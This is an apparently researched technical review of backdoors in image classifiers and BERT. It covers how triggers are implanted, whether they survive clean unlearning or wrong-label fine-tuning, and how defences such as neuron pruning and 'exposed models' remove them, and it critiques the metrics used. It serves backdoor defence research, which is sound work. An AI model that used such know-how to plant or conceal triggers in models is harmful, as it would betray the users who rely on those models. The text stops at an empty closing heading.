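# Do backdoor features survive unlearning better than clean features? The argument and the evidence from weights

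## Backdoors, gradient ascent and three meanings of "resilient"

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. On all other inputs the network works normally. Researchers trying to remove backdoors have found that if they deliberately retrain such a network to fail at its normal task, its accuracy on that task often collapses while the trigger still works. The usual explanation is that the trigger relies on a few weights that ordinary inputs hardly use, so the retraining damages other weights. Whether this is right depends on what exactly survives, and researchers use words like "resilient" to mean several different things. Most of the experiments behind the explanation date from 2017 to 2024 and used small image classifiers.

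### How a backdoor gets into a network

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built the standard example of a backdoor with a small network that sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They added triggered copies of a random share of the training images, gave those copies the label an attacker would want, and retrained the network on the mixture. In one version, the network had to classify triggered images of one chosen digit as another, and they ran all 90 combinations. The network failed to give the attacker's label for at most 0.09% of triggered digits. Its error on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a clean network with 99.5% accuracy, so a user who tested it only on ordinary digits would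 have found nothing wrong.

Later work mostly uses a simpler arrangement, in which every triggered image, whatever it shows, should receive one class, the target label. It also tends to replace the digits with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Expose Before You Defend*, write a triggered image as

$$x_b = x \odot (1-m) + \Delta \odot m$$

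where $x$ is the clean image, $\Delta$ the trigger pattern, $m$ a mask and $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel. For a corner patch, $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, so the patch replaces the pixels beneath it. Small mask values over the whole picture give a faint overlay instead, which is how the widely used "Blended" attack works.

Two numbers describe the outcome: clean accuracy (CA) and attack success rate (ASR). Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, define them as

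$$\mathrm{CA} = P[M(x) = y], \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = P[M(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the network's prediction, $y$ is the true class, $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger, and $t$ is the target label. The ASR excludes images whose true class is $t$, because a working network would label them $t$ even without the trigger.

A high ASR does not by itself show that the trigger still makes a difference. A network that ignores its input and always predicts $t$ has an ASR of 100% and, with ten equally common classes, a CA of 10%. Li and colleagues report that a backdoored network retrained to fail on clean images predicts the target label for any input. The ASR also covers only the trigger being tested. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), unlearning reduced the original trigger's ASR to near-random levels, but other triggers that the researchers constructed remained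 highly effective.

Arguments about where a backdoor sits also need some vocabulary for the network's parts. Each layer computes

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

from the previous layer's outputs $a_{i-1}$. The weights $w_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ are the numbers that training adjusts. A neuron is one unit of the layer: it forms a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through the function $\phi$, commonly ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. In an image network many neurons share one small block of weights, a filter, which the network applies at every position of the picture.

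The meaning of "neuron" varies between papers. In *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), pruning a neuron means removing a whole output channel, which is everything one filter produces. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats a neuron as a row of weights and calls each entry a "subweight". A backdoor that occupies forty neurons may therefore involve many thousands of weights. A backdoor neuron is one whose removal or activation strongly affects the backdoor, and it may also serve clean inputs.

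### One network, two tasks

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, described training on poisoned data as learning two tasks at once. With clean examples $D_c$ and triggered examples $D_b$, the network minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_c}[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_b}[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)]$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. Nothing in this formula divides the network into parts. The same sum is still in use: Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, apply it to text classifiers, some of them built on language models with seven billion parameters.

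The division came with Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, who wrote the objective as

$$\min_{\theta = \theta_c \cup \theta_b} \; \mathbb{E}_{D_c}[\mathcal{L}(f(x_c;\theta_c), y_c)] + \mathbb{E}_{D_b}[\mathcal{L}(f(x_b;\theta_b), y_b)]$$

with $\theta_c$ for the clean neurons and $\theta_b$ for the backdoor neurons. Their reason is that an attacker wants clean performance left alone, so the two tasks must be largely independent. That is independence of behaviour, though, and separate weights do not follow from it. The authors add that $\theta_c$ and $\theta_b$ may overlap. Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, take over both the formula and the proviso, as does *Expose Before You Defend*.

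The proviso matters because, once overlap is allowed, the notation fits any network, including one in which every weight serves both tasks. The notation therefore names the hypothesis but provides no evidence for it. Heavy overlap can also occur in practice. In 2018, Liu and colleagues designed an attack that concentrates clean and backdoor behaviour on the same neurons to defeat pruning defences.

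### Training in reverse

Ordinary training takes small steps that lower the loss. Gradient ascent flips the sign:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f(X;\theta), Y)$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are a small batch of inputs and labels and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Min and colleagues give the update in this form and repeat it until accuracy on a small clean set falls below a threshold.

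The effect is easiest to see on the raw class scores $z$, which the network converts into probabilities $p$. For an example with label $y$, as Chapagain and colleagues write out,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq y)$$

Ascent therefore lowers the score of the labelled class and raises the score of every other class in proportion to that class's current probability. On an image that the network already classifies with near certainty, these changes are all close to zero, so the first steps do little. The changes grow as the network gets worse, and cross-entropy has no maximum at which they would return to zero, so experimenters have to decide when to stop. In their 2023 pruning study, Li and colleagues stop when clean accuracy falls to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. They found that further epochs made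 their defence worse, and they suspect exploding gradients.

Gradient ascent destroys different things depending on the data it is run on. Lin and colleagues call ascent on untriggered, correctly labelled images "clean unlearning" and ascent on triggered images with the target label "poison unlearning". Both are easy to confuse with two kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, partly because Xie and colleagues also use "unlearning" for training on wrong labels.

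| Procedure | Images | Labels | Step | What it works against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean unlearning | Untriggered | Correct | Ascent | Normal classification |
| Poison unlearning | Triggered | Target label | Ascent | Response to the trigger |
| Fine-tuning on wrong labels | Untriggered | Deliberately wrong | Descent | Normal classification |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | Untriggered | Correct | Descent | Neither behaviour directly |

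Clean unlearning appeals to defenders because they need only a few clean images, 500 in many CIFAR-10 experiments, and don't need to have seen the trigger. Poison unlearning requires triggered examples or a good reconstruction of them. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* isolates suspicious training examples, then flips the sign of the backdoor term in the two-task loss and keeps the clean term to protect accuracy. Even then, gradient ascent may only redirect the trigger to a different class.

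Fine-tuning on wrong labels can produce the same low CA as clean unlearning, but it pushes the weights differently. Xie and colleagues shift each label to the next class and train as usual, so every image has a specific wrong class as its target. The gradient is large at the start, when the network gives that class almost no probability, and shrinks as the network learns the wrong answer. Gradient ascent, by contrast, starts slowly and speeds up. A result from one procedure is therefore only suggestive for the other.

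Fine-tuning on correct labels is the opposite case. Xie and colleagues note that it tends to preserve normal accuracy and weaken the backdoor somewhat. It often fails against strong attacks, and *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) suggests that this is because the network already fits the clean images, so fine-tuning makes only minor changes to its weights. This is consistent with the gradient formula, since $p_y$ is already close to 1. Clean fine-tuning may therefore leave the backdoor's weights alone only because it leaves nearly all weights alone. That explanation doesn't apply to clean unlearning, which does break the clean behaviour.

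### The argument under test

The usual explanation for a trigger that outlives clean unlearning has five steps.

1. A trigger is narrow. It is the same simple pattern in every poisoned image, whereas "cat" covers an enormous variety of pictures.
2. A feature that simple needs few weights, so the network devotes few neurons to it.
3. Clean images rarely activate those neurons.
4. A neuron that stays inactive on a batch of images receives little or no gradient from that batch.
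5. Ascent on clean images therefore damages the clean weights and spares the backdoor weights, so CA falls and ASR stays high, as Li and colleagues observed in 2023.

There is decent indirect evidence for step 1. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* tracked nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that the loss on triggered images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones. For six of the nine attacks, the loss on triggered images was almost zero after two passes through the data. But a task can be easy to learn without being narrow in the sense the argument depends on, and some triggers cover the entire image.

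Step 2 is sometimes assumed as part of a definition. Min and colleagues say a network has a backdoor only if some set of neurons, with fewer members than a small constant, produces the target label when active. This definition may describe known attacks well, but it isn't evidence that backdoors are compact, because it excludes diffuse ones.

The early evidence for step 3 is mixed. In their digit network, Gu and colleagues saw first-layer filters that appeared dedicated to the trigger. In a larger traffic-sign detector they found no such filters, although three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer activated only when the trigger was present. They suspected that the larger network builds up its trigger detector over several layers. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of neurons, dormant on clean inputs, in face and speech recognition networks.

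Step 4 follows from arithmetic if a neuron is completely inactive on clean images. When a ReLU neuron's weighted sum is negative, its output and slope are both zero, so the gradient is zero for the weights leading into and out of it. A neuron that is only weakly active on clean images still gets some gradient. Liu and colleagues used steps 3 and 4 in 2018 to explain why fine-tuning on correct labels leaves backdoor neurons unchanged, so the reasoning predates the gradient ascent experiments it now accompanies.

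The argument is weakest between steps 2 and 3. A small set of neurons can still be active on clean data, and the attack designed to defeat pruning ensures this. The number of weights the backdoor uses does not determine how much clean and triggered inputs share the same weights. A simple linear model can also lose its clean features first, even if the backdoor is not limited to a few weights.

### Three claims that come apart

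Min and colleagues write that backdoor neurons show "resilience" under clean unlearning. They mean that the neurons' function is resilient, since the response to the trigger stays intact or even grows stronger while the weights behind it move a long way. Their method for finding these neurons assumes that the neurons' weights change the most. Lin and colleagues likewise report that the neurons that move most in clean unlearning tend to be the ones that move most in poison unlearning. These findings fit poorly with the word "spares" in step 5, but they are compatible with a trigger that still works.

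Functional persistence means that the trigger still works after an update that damages clean accuracy (CA). Experimenters measure it by comparing CA and attack success rate (ASR) before and after the update.

Concentration means that a behaviour depends on a small share of the network's neurons or weights. It is a property of the network as it stands, and the natural test is to remove neurons and measure the ASR. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that in CLIP, a family of models that link images to text, knowledge of the trigger is separable from clean knowledge in weight space. Separability does not imply concentration, because a separable direction could still involve every weight a little.

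Weight change is how far a weight or neuron moves during unlearning. Lin and colleagues add up the absolute changes over all the weights of neuron $k$ in layer $l$:

$$\mathrm{NWC}^{(l)k} = \sum_i \left| \theta_{ul}^{(l)ki} - \theta_{bd}^{(l)ki} \right|$$

with $\theta_{bd}$ the weights of the backdoored network and $\theta_{ul}$ the weights after unlearning. Absolute values discard direction, so the score is the same whether a change strengthens the backdoor or weakens it.

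The digit classifier with the corner patch shows that none of these properties implies another. Persistence and concentration, for example, can each occur without the other. If a single neuron detects both the patch and the tail of a handwritten 2, gradient ascent on clean digits destroys that neuron and the backdoor with it. If the detector is instead spread thinly over most of the network's neurons, through weights that clean digits never use, the backdoor survives.

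A backdoor can persist through a large weight change and fail after a small one. Suppose the patch acts on the target class through one weight, and the trigger works whenever that weight exceeds 3. If unlearning moves the weight from 5 to 50, a change of 45, the trigger works better than before. If unlearning moves it from 3.01 to 2.99, a change of 0.02, the trigger fails.

How concentrated a backdoor is does not determine how much its weights change. Suppose ten neurons out of a thousand carry the whole backdoor. Clean ascent may leave their weights unchanged if clean digits never activate them, or move them further than any others if they also feed a class score that the ascent changes strongly. Large weight changes also don't show that a backdoor is concentrated, because some ten neurons would still move the most if all thousand carried an equal share of it.

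## Unlearning clean images: Reconstructive Neuron Pruning and exposed models

Li and colleagues developed Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, a defence published in 2023 that unlearns clean images to find backdoor neurons and delete them. During this work, they saw that triggers still worked after the network had lost its accuracy on clean images. Their experiments are good evidence that many backdoors depend on few neurons, but much weaker evidence that the response to the trigger survives unlearning, because the unlearned network gives the target label to clean images too.

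### Unlearn, recover, prune

The method requires a backdoored network and 500 clean images, which is 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Most of the experiments use ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. Li and colleagues poisoned 8% or 10% of its training images, depending on the attack, and made aeroplanes (class 0) the target label.

The first step, clean unlearning on the 500 images, reaches the 10% stopping point after 5 to 15 passes. Li and colleagues call this "neuron-level" unlearning because each weight can change independently.

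The second step tries to restore accuracy with much less freedom. It freezes the unlearned weights $\hat\theta$ and gives each filter a single multiplier. Together the multipliers form a mask $m$. All of them start at 1, and ordinary training on the same 500 images adjusts them:

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_d}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\, m \odot \hat\theta),\, y)\right]$$

Here $D_d$ is the set of 500 images and $n$ is the number of filters. A multiplier of 0 switches its filter off.

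In the last step, the defender discards the unlearned weights, returns to the original backdoored network and deletes the filters whose multipliers ended below a threshold. The defender raises the threshold until clean accuracy has dropped by about two percentage points, so choosing it requires no triggered images.

### Why recovery has to be coarser than unlearning

Li and colleagues ran unlearning and recovery on either single weights or whole filters, and tested all four combinations on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets patch. When both steps worked at the same level, the backdoor's features hardly changed. Filter-level unlearning followed by weight-level recovery weakened them in the deepest block of layers but not in an earlier one. Only weight-level unlearning followed by filter-level recovery removed them throughout.

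The matched combinations fail because recovery can adjust everything that unlearning adjusted. It can return the clean weights to roughly where they were, and then nothing distinguishes the backdoor neurons from the rest. With only one multiplier per filter, recovery can't repair individual weights and has to lower the loss in some other way.

Li and colleagues think the network then reuses its dormant backdoor neurons to make up for the lost clean features. That is hard to reconcile with how the mask works. Each filter's multiplier starts at 1 and can't exceed 1, so recovery can only turn filters down, and it switches the backdoor filters off by taking them close to zero.

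They also observe that the unlearned network labels clean images as the target class, which suggests a simpler explanation. The quickest way to lower the loss on those images may be to turn down whichever filters push them towards that class. If so, the mask finds backdoor filters because unlearning has made them influential on clean images. This explanation doesn't need step 5's assumption that unlearning left those filters untouched.

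### How many neurons the defence removes

Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, pruning cut the average ASR from 96.34% to 5.03%, while average clean accuracy fell from 93.54% to 92.18%. The defence did worst against Dynamic, an attack whose trigger varies from image to image, with 15.24% of triggered images still receiving the target label. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the average ASR over five attacks fell from 93.89% to 8.87%. The pruned networks still classify clean images well, so general damage can't explain why the ASR fell.

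Li and colleagues also tested fine-pruning, a much simpler 2018 method that deletes the neurons least active on clean images. It left an average ASR of 56.45%. If backdoor neurons were reliably the least active on clean data, as stated in step 3 of the argument, fine-pruning should have lowered the ASR much further.

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning deleted 41 neurons for the BadNets patch. Across the twelve attacks, the number ranged from 28 for Blend to 155. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, count 4,810 neurons in ResNet-18, so 41 is 0.9% of the network and 155 is 3.2%. Blend's trigger covers the whole image, so even a large trigger can depend on few neurons.

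Each of these neurons is a whole filter with up to 4,608 weights, so 41 of them may contain well over 100,000 weights. The number of neurons that must be removed also depends on the method. Wu and Wang's defence, which selects neurons by their sensitivity to small disturbances, had to remove 94 to disable the same BadNets backdoor.

Li and colleagues report what happens to the BadNets backdoor as the threshold rises:

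| Threshold | Neurons pruned | ASR | CA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 100% | 93.40% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 100% | 93.39% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 95.5% | 92.84% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81% | 92.80% |
| 0.7 | 41 | 0.2% | 92.22% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0% | 91.17% |
| 0.8 | 178 | 0% | 86.92% |

Deleting 23 neurons leaves the trigger working on four images in five, and deleting another 18 stops it almost completely. Either the neurons can partly compensate for one another's loss, or the mask ranks some of the most important ones last. The drop may also look more sudden than it is, because ASR records only which class scores highest. The target class can therefore lose most of its lead before ASR falls.

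Li and colleagues also applied the mask to one of ResNet-18's four blocks at a time. Deleting between 55 and 67 neurons from any single block brought the ASR below 10%. The backdoor therefore runs through the whole depth of the network, and a defender can disable it at several places. Removing the 41 neurons is one way to disable the backdoor, but the number of neurons that take part in it could be much larger.

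Pruning only the first block reduced clean accuracy to 73.37%, while pruning only the last block left it at 93.61%, slightly above its value before pruning. This is consistent with more overlap between clean and triggered processing in early layers, though the mask may also just be less accurate there.

### What each step contributes

Li and colleagues tested the method's components separately on five of the attacks: BadNets, Dynamic, SIG (a wave pattern over the image), CL (a patch on correctly labelled images) and FC (which makes triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network). The table gives the range of results after pruning.

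| Version | ASR | CA |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.20–15.24% | 90.18–94.62% |
| Without recovery | 0–7.52% | 11.82–40.50% |
| Without unlearning | 90.61–100% | 91.26–94.57% |
| Wrong labels instead of ascent | 0.73–76.06% | 71.12–93.78% |

Without the recovery step, the method needs a different rule for choosing which neurons to remove. Li and colleagues write that "the neurons that DO NOT change much during the unlearning process should be removed", because they expect unlearning to alter only the clean ones. With recovery, they instead remove the neurons "that change the MOST" during that step, which are the backdoor neurons.

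The evidence for the claim about unlearning is thin. Pruning the least-changed neurons removed the backdoor but left networks with clean accuracy between 12% and 41%. Networks this damaged may fail on triggered images for the same reason they fail on clean ones. Pruning an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would have shown whether the choice of neurons mattered. Lin and colleagues measured how far each neuron moves and found the opposite pattern.

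The comparison with wrong labels is also narrow, because Li and colleagues used only the unlearned network's own predictions as the wrong labels. That network tends to predict the target label for clean images, so most of those labels were probably the target label. The result is therefore a poor guide to other kinds of wrong-label training, such as shifting every label to the next class.

The version without unlearning fails completely in the 2023 experiments, and Li and colleagues conclude that unlearning is indispensable. Their 2024 extension, *Expose Before You Defend*, makes this less certain. It applied a similar procedure of learning a mask and then pruning to ten backdoored ResNet-18 networks. The procedure worked even without unlearning, reducing the average ASR to 7.53%. Clean unlearning beforehand was still useful, lowering the average to 1.37%.

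### Where the separation breaks down

The method gets less precise as the attacker poisons fewer images. With the BadNets patch, clean accuracy after pruning was 92.22% at a poisoning rate of 10%, 90.26% at 5% and 84.8% at 1%. With only 250 poisoned images it fell to 56.32%, and fine-tuning brought it back to just 77.29%. (Li and colleagues print this last rate as 0.05%, but 250 of 50,000 images is 0.5%.)

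Before the defence, those 250 images produced an ASR of 99.18%. A backdoor can therefore work almost perfectly and still be hard to separate from clean behaviour. Li and colleagues suspect that at low poisoning rates the backdoor neurons are hidden among the clean ones. The neuron counts above come from heavily poisoned networks and may not apply when an attacker poisons one image in 200.

The defence's results also depend on the architecture. On EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, it brought the ASR for three attacks below 5% but lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 12 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to the sparse neurons of lightweight designs. That can't be the full explanation, because the defence worked well on MobileNet-V2, which is also lightweight. The EfficientNet models had a clean accuracy of only about 76% before any pruning, so poor training may have contributed.

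Using more clean images can make the pruned model less accurate. For the Dynamic and CL attacks, clean accuracy after pruning fell from nearly 90% to below 30% when the defender used 5,000 clean images instead of a few hundred. Both attacks alter the whole image, and Li and colleagues think the defence fails to separate their triggers from clean features. If backdoor and clean neurons were distinct sets, more clean data should make them easier to tell apart.

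### Exposed models

In 2024, Li and colleagues made the unlearning step a separate tool. They call a network an "exposed model" when it has lost its clean accuracy but still has a high attack success rate (ASR), and they start from it to detect and remove backdoors.

Their version of clean unlearning caps the loss to prevent the exploding gradients that they had suspected in 2023. They write the objective as

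$$\max_{\theta_c} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_d}\left|\mathcal{L}(f(x;\,\theta_c \cup \theta_b),\, y) - \gamma\right|$$

with $\gamma = 40$. Taken literally, this has the wrong sign. While the loss is below 40, increasing its distance from 40 means lowering it, which is ordinary training. The procedure that they describe in their appendix is simpler: run gradient ascent on all the weights, and stop once clean accuracy falls below 10% or the loss exceeds 40.

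A classifier that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of 2.3, whereas a loss of 40 means that it gives the correct class a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. A network can therefore reach 10% accuracy by being extremely confident in wrong answers rather than by guessing.

To compare ways of exposing a backdoor, Li and colleagues define a score from the ASR and CA over the first $t$ passes of the procedure:

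$$\mathrm{BEM} = \frac{\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\left(\mathrm{ASR}_i - \mathrm{CA}_i\right)}{\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\mathrm{ASR}_i} = 1 - \frac{\overline{\mathrm{CA}}}{\overline{\mathrm{ASR}}}$$

The bars show averages over those passes. An untouched backdoored network, for which both numbers are high, scored 0.07 on average. The table shows the average scores of four methods over ten attacks on CIFAR-10.

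| Method | What it does to the network | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean unlearning | Gradient ascent on clean images | 0.92 |
| Weight perturbation | Limited changes to the weights that raise the clean loss | 0.88 |
| Wrong labels | Ordinary training on clean images with random labels | 0.76 |
| Pruning | Deletes neurons that matter for clean images | 0.64 |

The ranking is less informative than it appears. Clean unlearning beats weight perturbation on only six of the ten attacks. For pruning, Li and colleagues aimed for a clean accuracy of about 30% with an ASR of at least 90%, which largely fixes the score at about 0.67. The score is also a ratio, so a network with an ASR of 50% and a clean accuracy of 5% scores the same as one with 100% and 10%, even though the first network's backdoor succeeds half as often.

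A more serious problem is that a network can score well without responding to the trigger. A network that labels every image as an aeroplane scores 0.90, because its CA is a tenth of its ASR. This score is above the average for weight perturbation and just below the average for clean unlearning.

For three attacks, clean unlearning scored 0.99, which requires an average clean accuracy of 1% or less. Those networks must have mislabelled most real aeroplanes too, so they did not simply label every image an aeroplane. But they could still have labelled every image from the other nine classes an aeroplane, with or without the trigger. ASR covers only those nine classes, so it alone can't show whether the trigger made a difference.

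The same paper extends the method to text, using BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. Some triggers were rare words such as "cf", and others were whole sentences. On two sets of film reviews, unlearning greatly reduced clean accuracy for four attacks but left the ASR largely unchanged.

These results are even harder to interpret than the image results, because the reviews have only two labels, positive and negative. If the target label is "positive", the ASR is the share of negative reviews that the model classifies as positive, which is the only mistake it can make on a negative review. If unlearning makes the model misclassify every review, the ASR is therefore 100%, even if the trigger has no effect.

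Removing the backdoors gives more direct evidence. After recovery and pruning, average ASRs were between 16.98% and 24.09% on four text datasets, compared with 1.65% for the image attacks. On average, the method did better than fine-tuning on all four datasets, though by barely more than one point on IMDB film reviews. A small set of responsible neurons seems harder to find in BERT, at least with this mask, which covers only the normalisation layers.

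A backdoor that survives clean unlearning can become easier to remove by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on correct labels left an average ASR of 38.29% in the original image networks, but 6.88% in networks that had first undergone clean unlearning. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes the backdoor neurons to make up for the lost accuracy. Training on wrong labels before fine-tuning hardly helped, leaving an ASR of 33.46%. Although this training also destroys clean accuracy, it seems to leave the backdoor in a different state than clean unlearning does.

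### The collapse to the target label

Unlearned networks tend to predict the target label for any input, and Li and colleagues had already used this in 2023 to identify the attacker's target. Their guess, based on the unlearned network's predictions on clean images, was right every time for all ten attacks they tested. Neural Cleanse, a standard method that searches for a small pattern that can flip every image to a given class, was right between 0% and 95% of the time, depending on the attack.

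This is convenient for a defender, but it undermines the usual evidence for functional persistence, because triggered images would receive that label anyway.

This could happen in the digit classifier. Suppose one neuron detects the corner patch and raises the score for the target digit, 7. Ascent on clean digits can make the network wrong by increasing that neuron's offset until it is active on every image. The network then predicts 7 for every image. ASR is 100% and CA is about 10%, as they would be if the backdoor had been preserved, but the patch no longer affects the prediction.

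In this example, the model has kept the connection from the neuron to the target class but can no longer detect the patch. A backdoor needs both the connection and the detection. The standard measurements don't show whether an exposed model has kept the whole backdoor or only the connection to the target class.

Gradient ascent might push any network towards a single class, because a wrong class that is slightly ahead gains the most from each step. But there is good evidence that a backdoor determines which class that is. Wu and Wang multiplied the weights and offsets of ResNet-18 neurons by factors close to 1, chosen to raise the loss on clean images. The predictions of a network without a backdoor drifted towards class 3, while two backdoored networks assigned most of the images they misclassified to the target label, class 0, with no trigger present.

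Poisoning also changes class sizes, which might have explained the result. In Wu and Wang's BadNets training set, the target class had 7,250 images and every other class had 4,750. To test this explanation, they trained a clean network on an equally unbalanced set, and it assigned far fewer images to the target class than the backdoored network did. They also tested a network with a SIG backdoor, which leaves the classes balanced, and it still misclassified images mostly as the target class.

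In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the same contrast. As they increased the disturbance, the backdoored network assigned more clean images to the target class, while the clean network did not. Both studies disturb weights within fixed limits, so they don't test unrestricted ascent, but they make it likely that the collapse in exposed models comes from the backdoor. Min and colleagues likewise argue that ascent can raise the clean loss by amplifying the contribution of backdoor neurons.

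### Which comparison would settle it

The missing baseline is the rate at which the exposed model gives the target label to the same images without the trigger. Writing $M'$ for the exposed model, the effect of the trigger is

$$P[M'(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t] \; - \; P[M'(x) = t \mid y \neq t]$$

The left term is the ASR. When it is 98%, the trigger still works if the right term is 12%, but adds almost nothing if the right term is 97%. When both terms are close to 100%, the predicted labels no longer show whether the trigger has an effect, so an experimenter would have to compare the target class's raw score on each image with and without the trigger.

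If exposed models really predict the target label for any input, the difference is close to zero. But *Expose Before You Defend* also reports a result that points the other way. STRIP, a method for detecting triggered images, overlays other pictures on an input and measures how uncertain the network's predictions become. Its average AUROC, a measure of how well two groups separate (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect), was 53.91% on the original networks and 90.94% after clean unlearning.

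A network whose output did not depend on the trigger could not produce that improvement. So at least some exposed models still react to the trigger, even if only their confidence changes. Networks that Xie and colleagues trained on wrong labels also respond differently to clean and triggered images.

Another option is an attack with no single target. In an "all-to-all" attack, the trigger moves each image to the class after its own, so a network that always gives the same answer has an ASR of only about 10%. Li and colleagues pruned three such backdoors in 2023, reducing their ASRs from 84–92% to 1.24–11.56%. They did not report the ASR straight after unlearning, which would have been a much better test of persistence than any of the single-target results.

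A second control would be to run ascent on a network that never had a backdoor. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) argue in *TARE* for similar controls when measuring how much defences reduce accuracy. They ran each defence on a poisoned network and on a "twin" with the same training recipe, schedule and random seed but at most ten poisoned images. Seven of eight defences reduced the twin's accuracy too, by 0.13 to 5.70 points, and the eighth, *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, destroyed it. Researchers who look only at the poisoned network would attribute that damage to the removal of the backdoor.

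In clean unlearning, a twin would show which class an ordinary network collapses to and how strongly. But it can't replace the comparison with and without the trigger. If only the backdoored network collapses, that proves the backdoor influenced the collapse, but the network may still have lost its ability to recognise the trigger.

### Unlearning one class at a time

*UMA* (Zhao, Li and Chen, 2024) largely avoids the collapse by design. It is meant to detect backdoors by reconstructing the trigger. But an optimiser searching for a pattern that makes the network classify every image as, say, an aeroplane may find one that exploits the features the network normally uses to recognise aeroplanes. *UMA* therefore removes those features before searching for the pattern, and repeats the procedure for every class.

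For a candidate class $k$, they adjust the network $M$ to a new version $M'$ by minimising

$$\sum_{x \in \chi_k} \left|M'(x)[k] - l_k\right| + \sum_{x \in \chi_o} \mathcal{L}(F'(x), y) + \beta \sum_{x \in \chi_o} \lVert M'(x) - M(x) \rVert$$

where $\chi_k$ contains clean images of class $k$, $\chi_o$ contains clean images of all other classes, $M'(x)[k]$ is the raw score for class $k$, and $F'$ gives the probabilities. The first term lowers the score for class $k$ on its own images, but only to $l_k$, the average that this score takes on other images. The remaining terms keep the other classes correctly labelled and their scores close to the original ones. Zhao and colleagues also freeze the first 40% to 50% of the layers.

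The network can't satisfy this objective by assigning every image to class $k$, because it must still recognise the other classes. If a small pattern still turns their images into class $k$, the pattern itself must be responsible. To rule out patterns that would work on any network, Zhao and colleagues train a separate clean model from scratch and discard patterns that also work on it.

They tested the method on 1,700 networks, 1,000 of which had backdoors. A detection competition supplied 1,000 of the 1,700, half of them backdoored, and on these the method reached an average AUROC of 91%, against 71.8% for Neural Cleanse. For five other attacks on CIFAR-10, the average was 91.2% with the full method, 89.6% without the clean-model check, and 65.6% without either the check or the unlearning. Removing the target class's clean features first makes backdoors easier to find.

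The makers of the competition networks implanted the backdoors while keeping the weights close to those of a clean model. Zhao and colleagues think that this spread each backdoor over many neurons. A detector that looks for a few compromised neurons did little better than guessing on these networks. If they are right, a backdoor can survive the removal of clean features without being concentrated in a few neurons.

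However, backdoors survive here partly because the floor on the score, the two preserving terms and the frozen layers protect them. Plain gradient ascent has none of these features. Zhao and colleagues also measure whether they can detect a backdoor, not how often the attacker's original trigger still works.

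## Fine-tuning on wrong labels: the BaDExpert experiments

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored networks in the ordinary way, but on clean images with deliberately wrong labels. The networks lost about half their accuracy while the trigger kept working, a result similar to that of clean unlearning. This is better evidence of functional persistence than the exposed models provide, because these networks can't simply be assigning the target label to everything. But the effect depends on a small learning rate, and it often reverses with correct labels.

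### Sixteen small steps

The procedure starts with a copy of the backdoored network and 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. Xie and colleagues shift each label to the next class and train the copy for a single pass with a learning rate of 0.0001, which takes only 16 updates in batches of 128 images. They call the resulting network a "backdoor expert". Random wrong labels and labels that spread the probability over all the wrong classes had the same effect, but shifted labels made it easier to find stable settings.

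The right learning rate varies with the network. It was 0.0001 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 for a 110-layer ResNet and 0.000001 for a large pre-trained vision transformer.

The optimiser is Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradient, so a weight with a small but steady gradient moves almost as far as one with a large gradient. Step 4 of the argument is that backdoor weights barely change because clean images produce little or no gradient for them. Under Adam, these weights barely change only if their gradient is practically zero or keeps changing sign.

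The procedure uses gradient descent, which is not interchangeable with ascent. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning worked less well against most attacks when wrong-label training replaced ascent. Li and colleagues suggest that ascent changes the most influential neurons, while descent tends to change all of them. They did not test this directly, because they compared the networks only after pruning.

### Accuracy falls first

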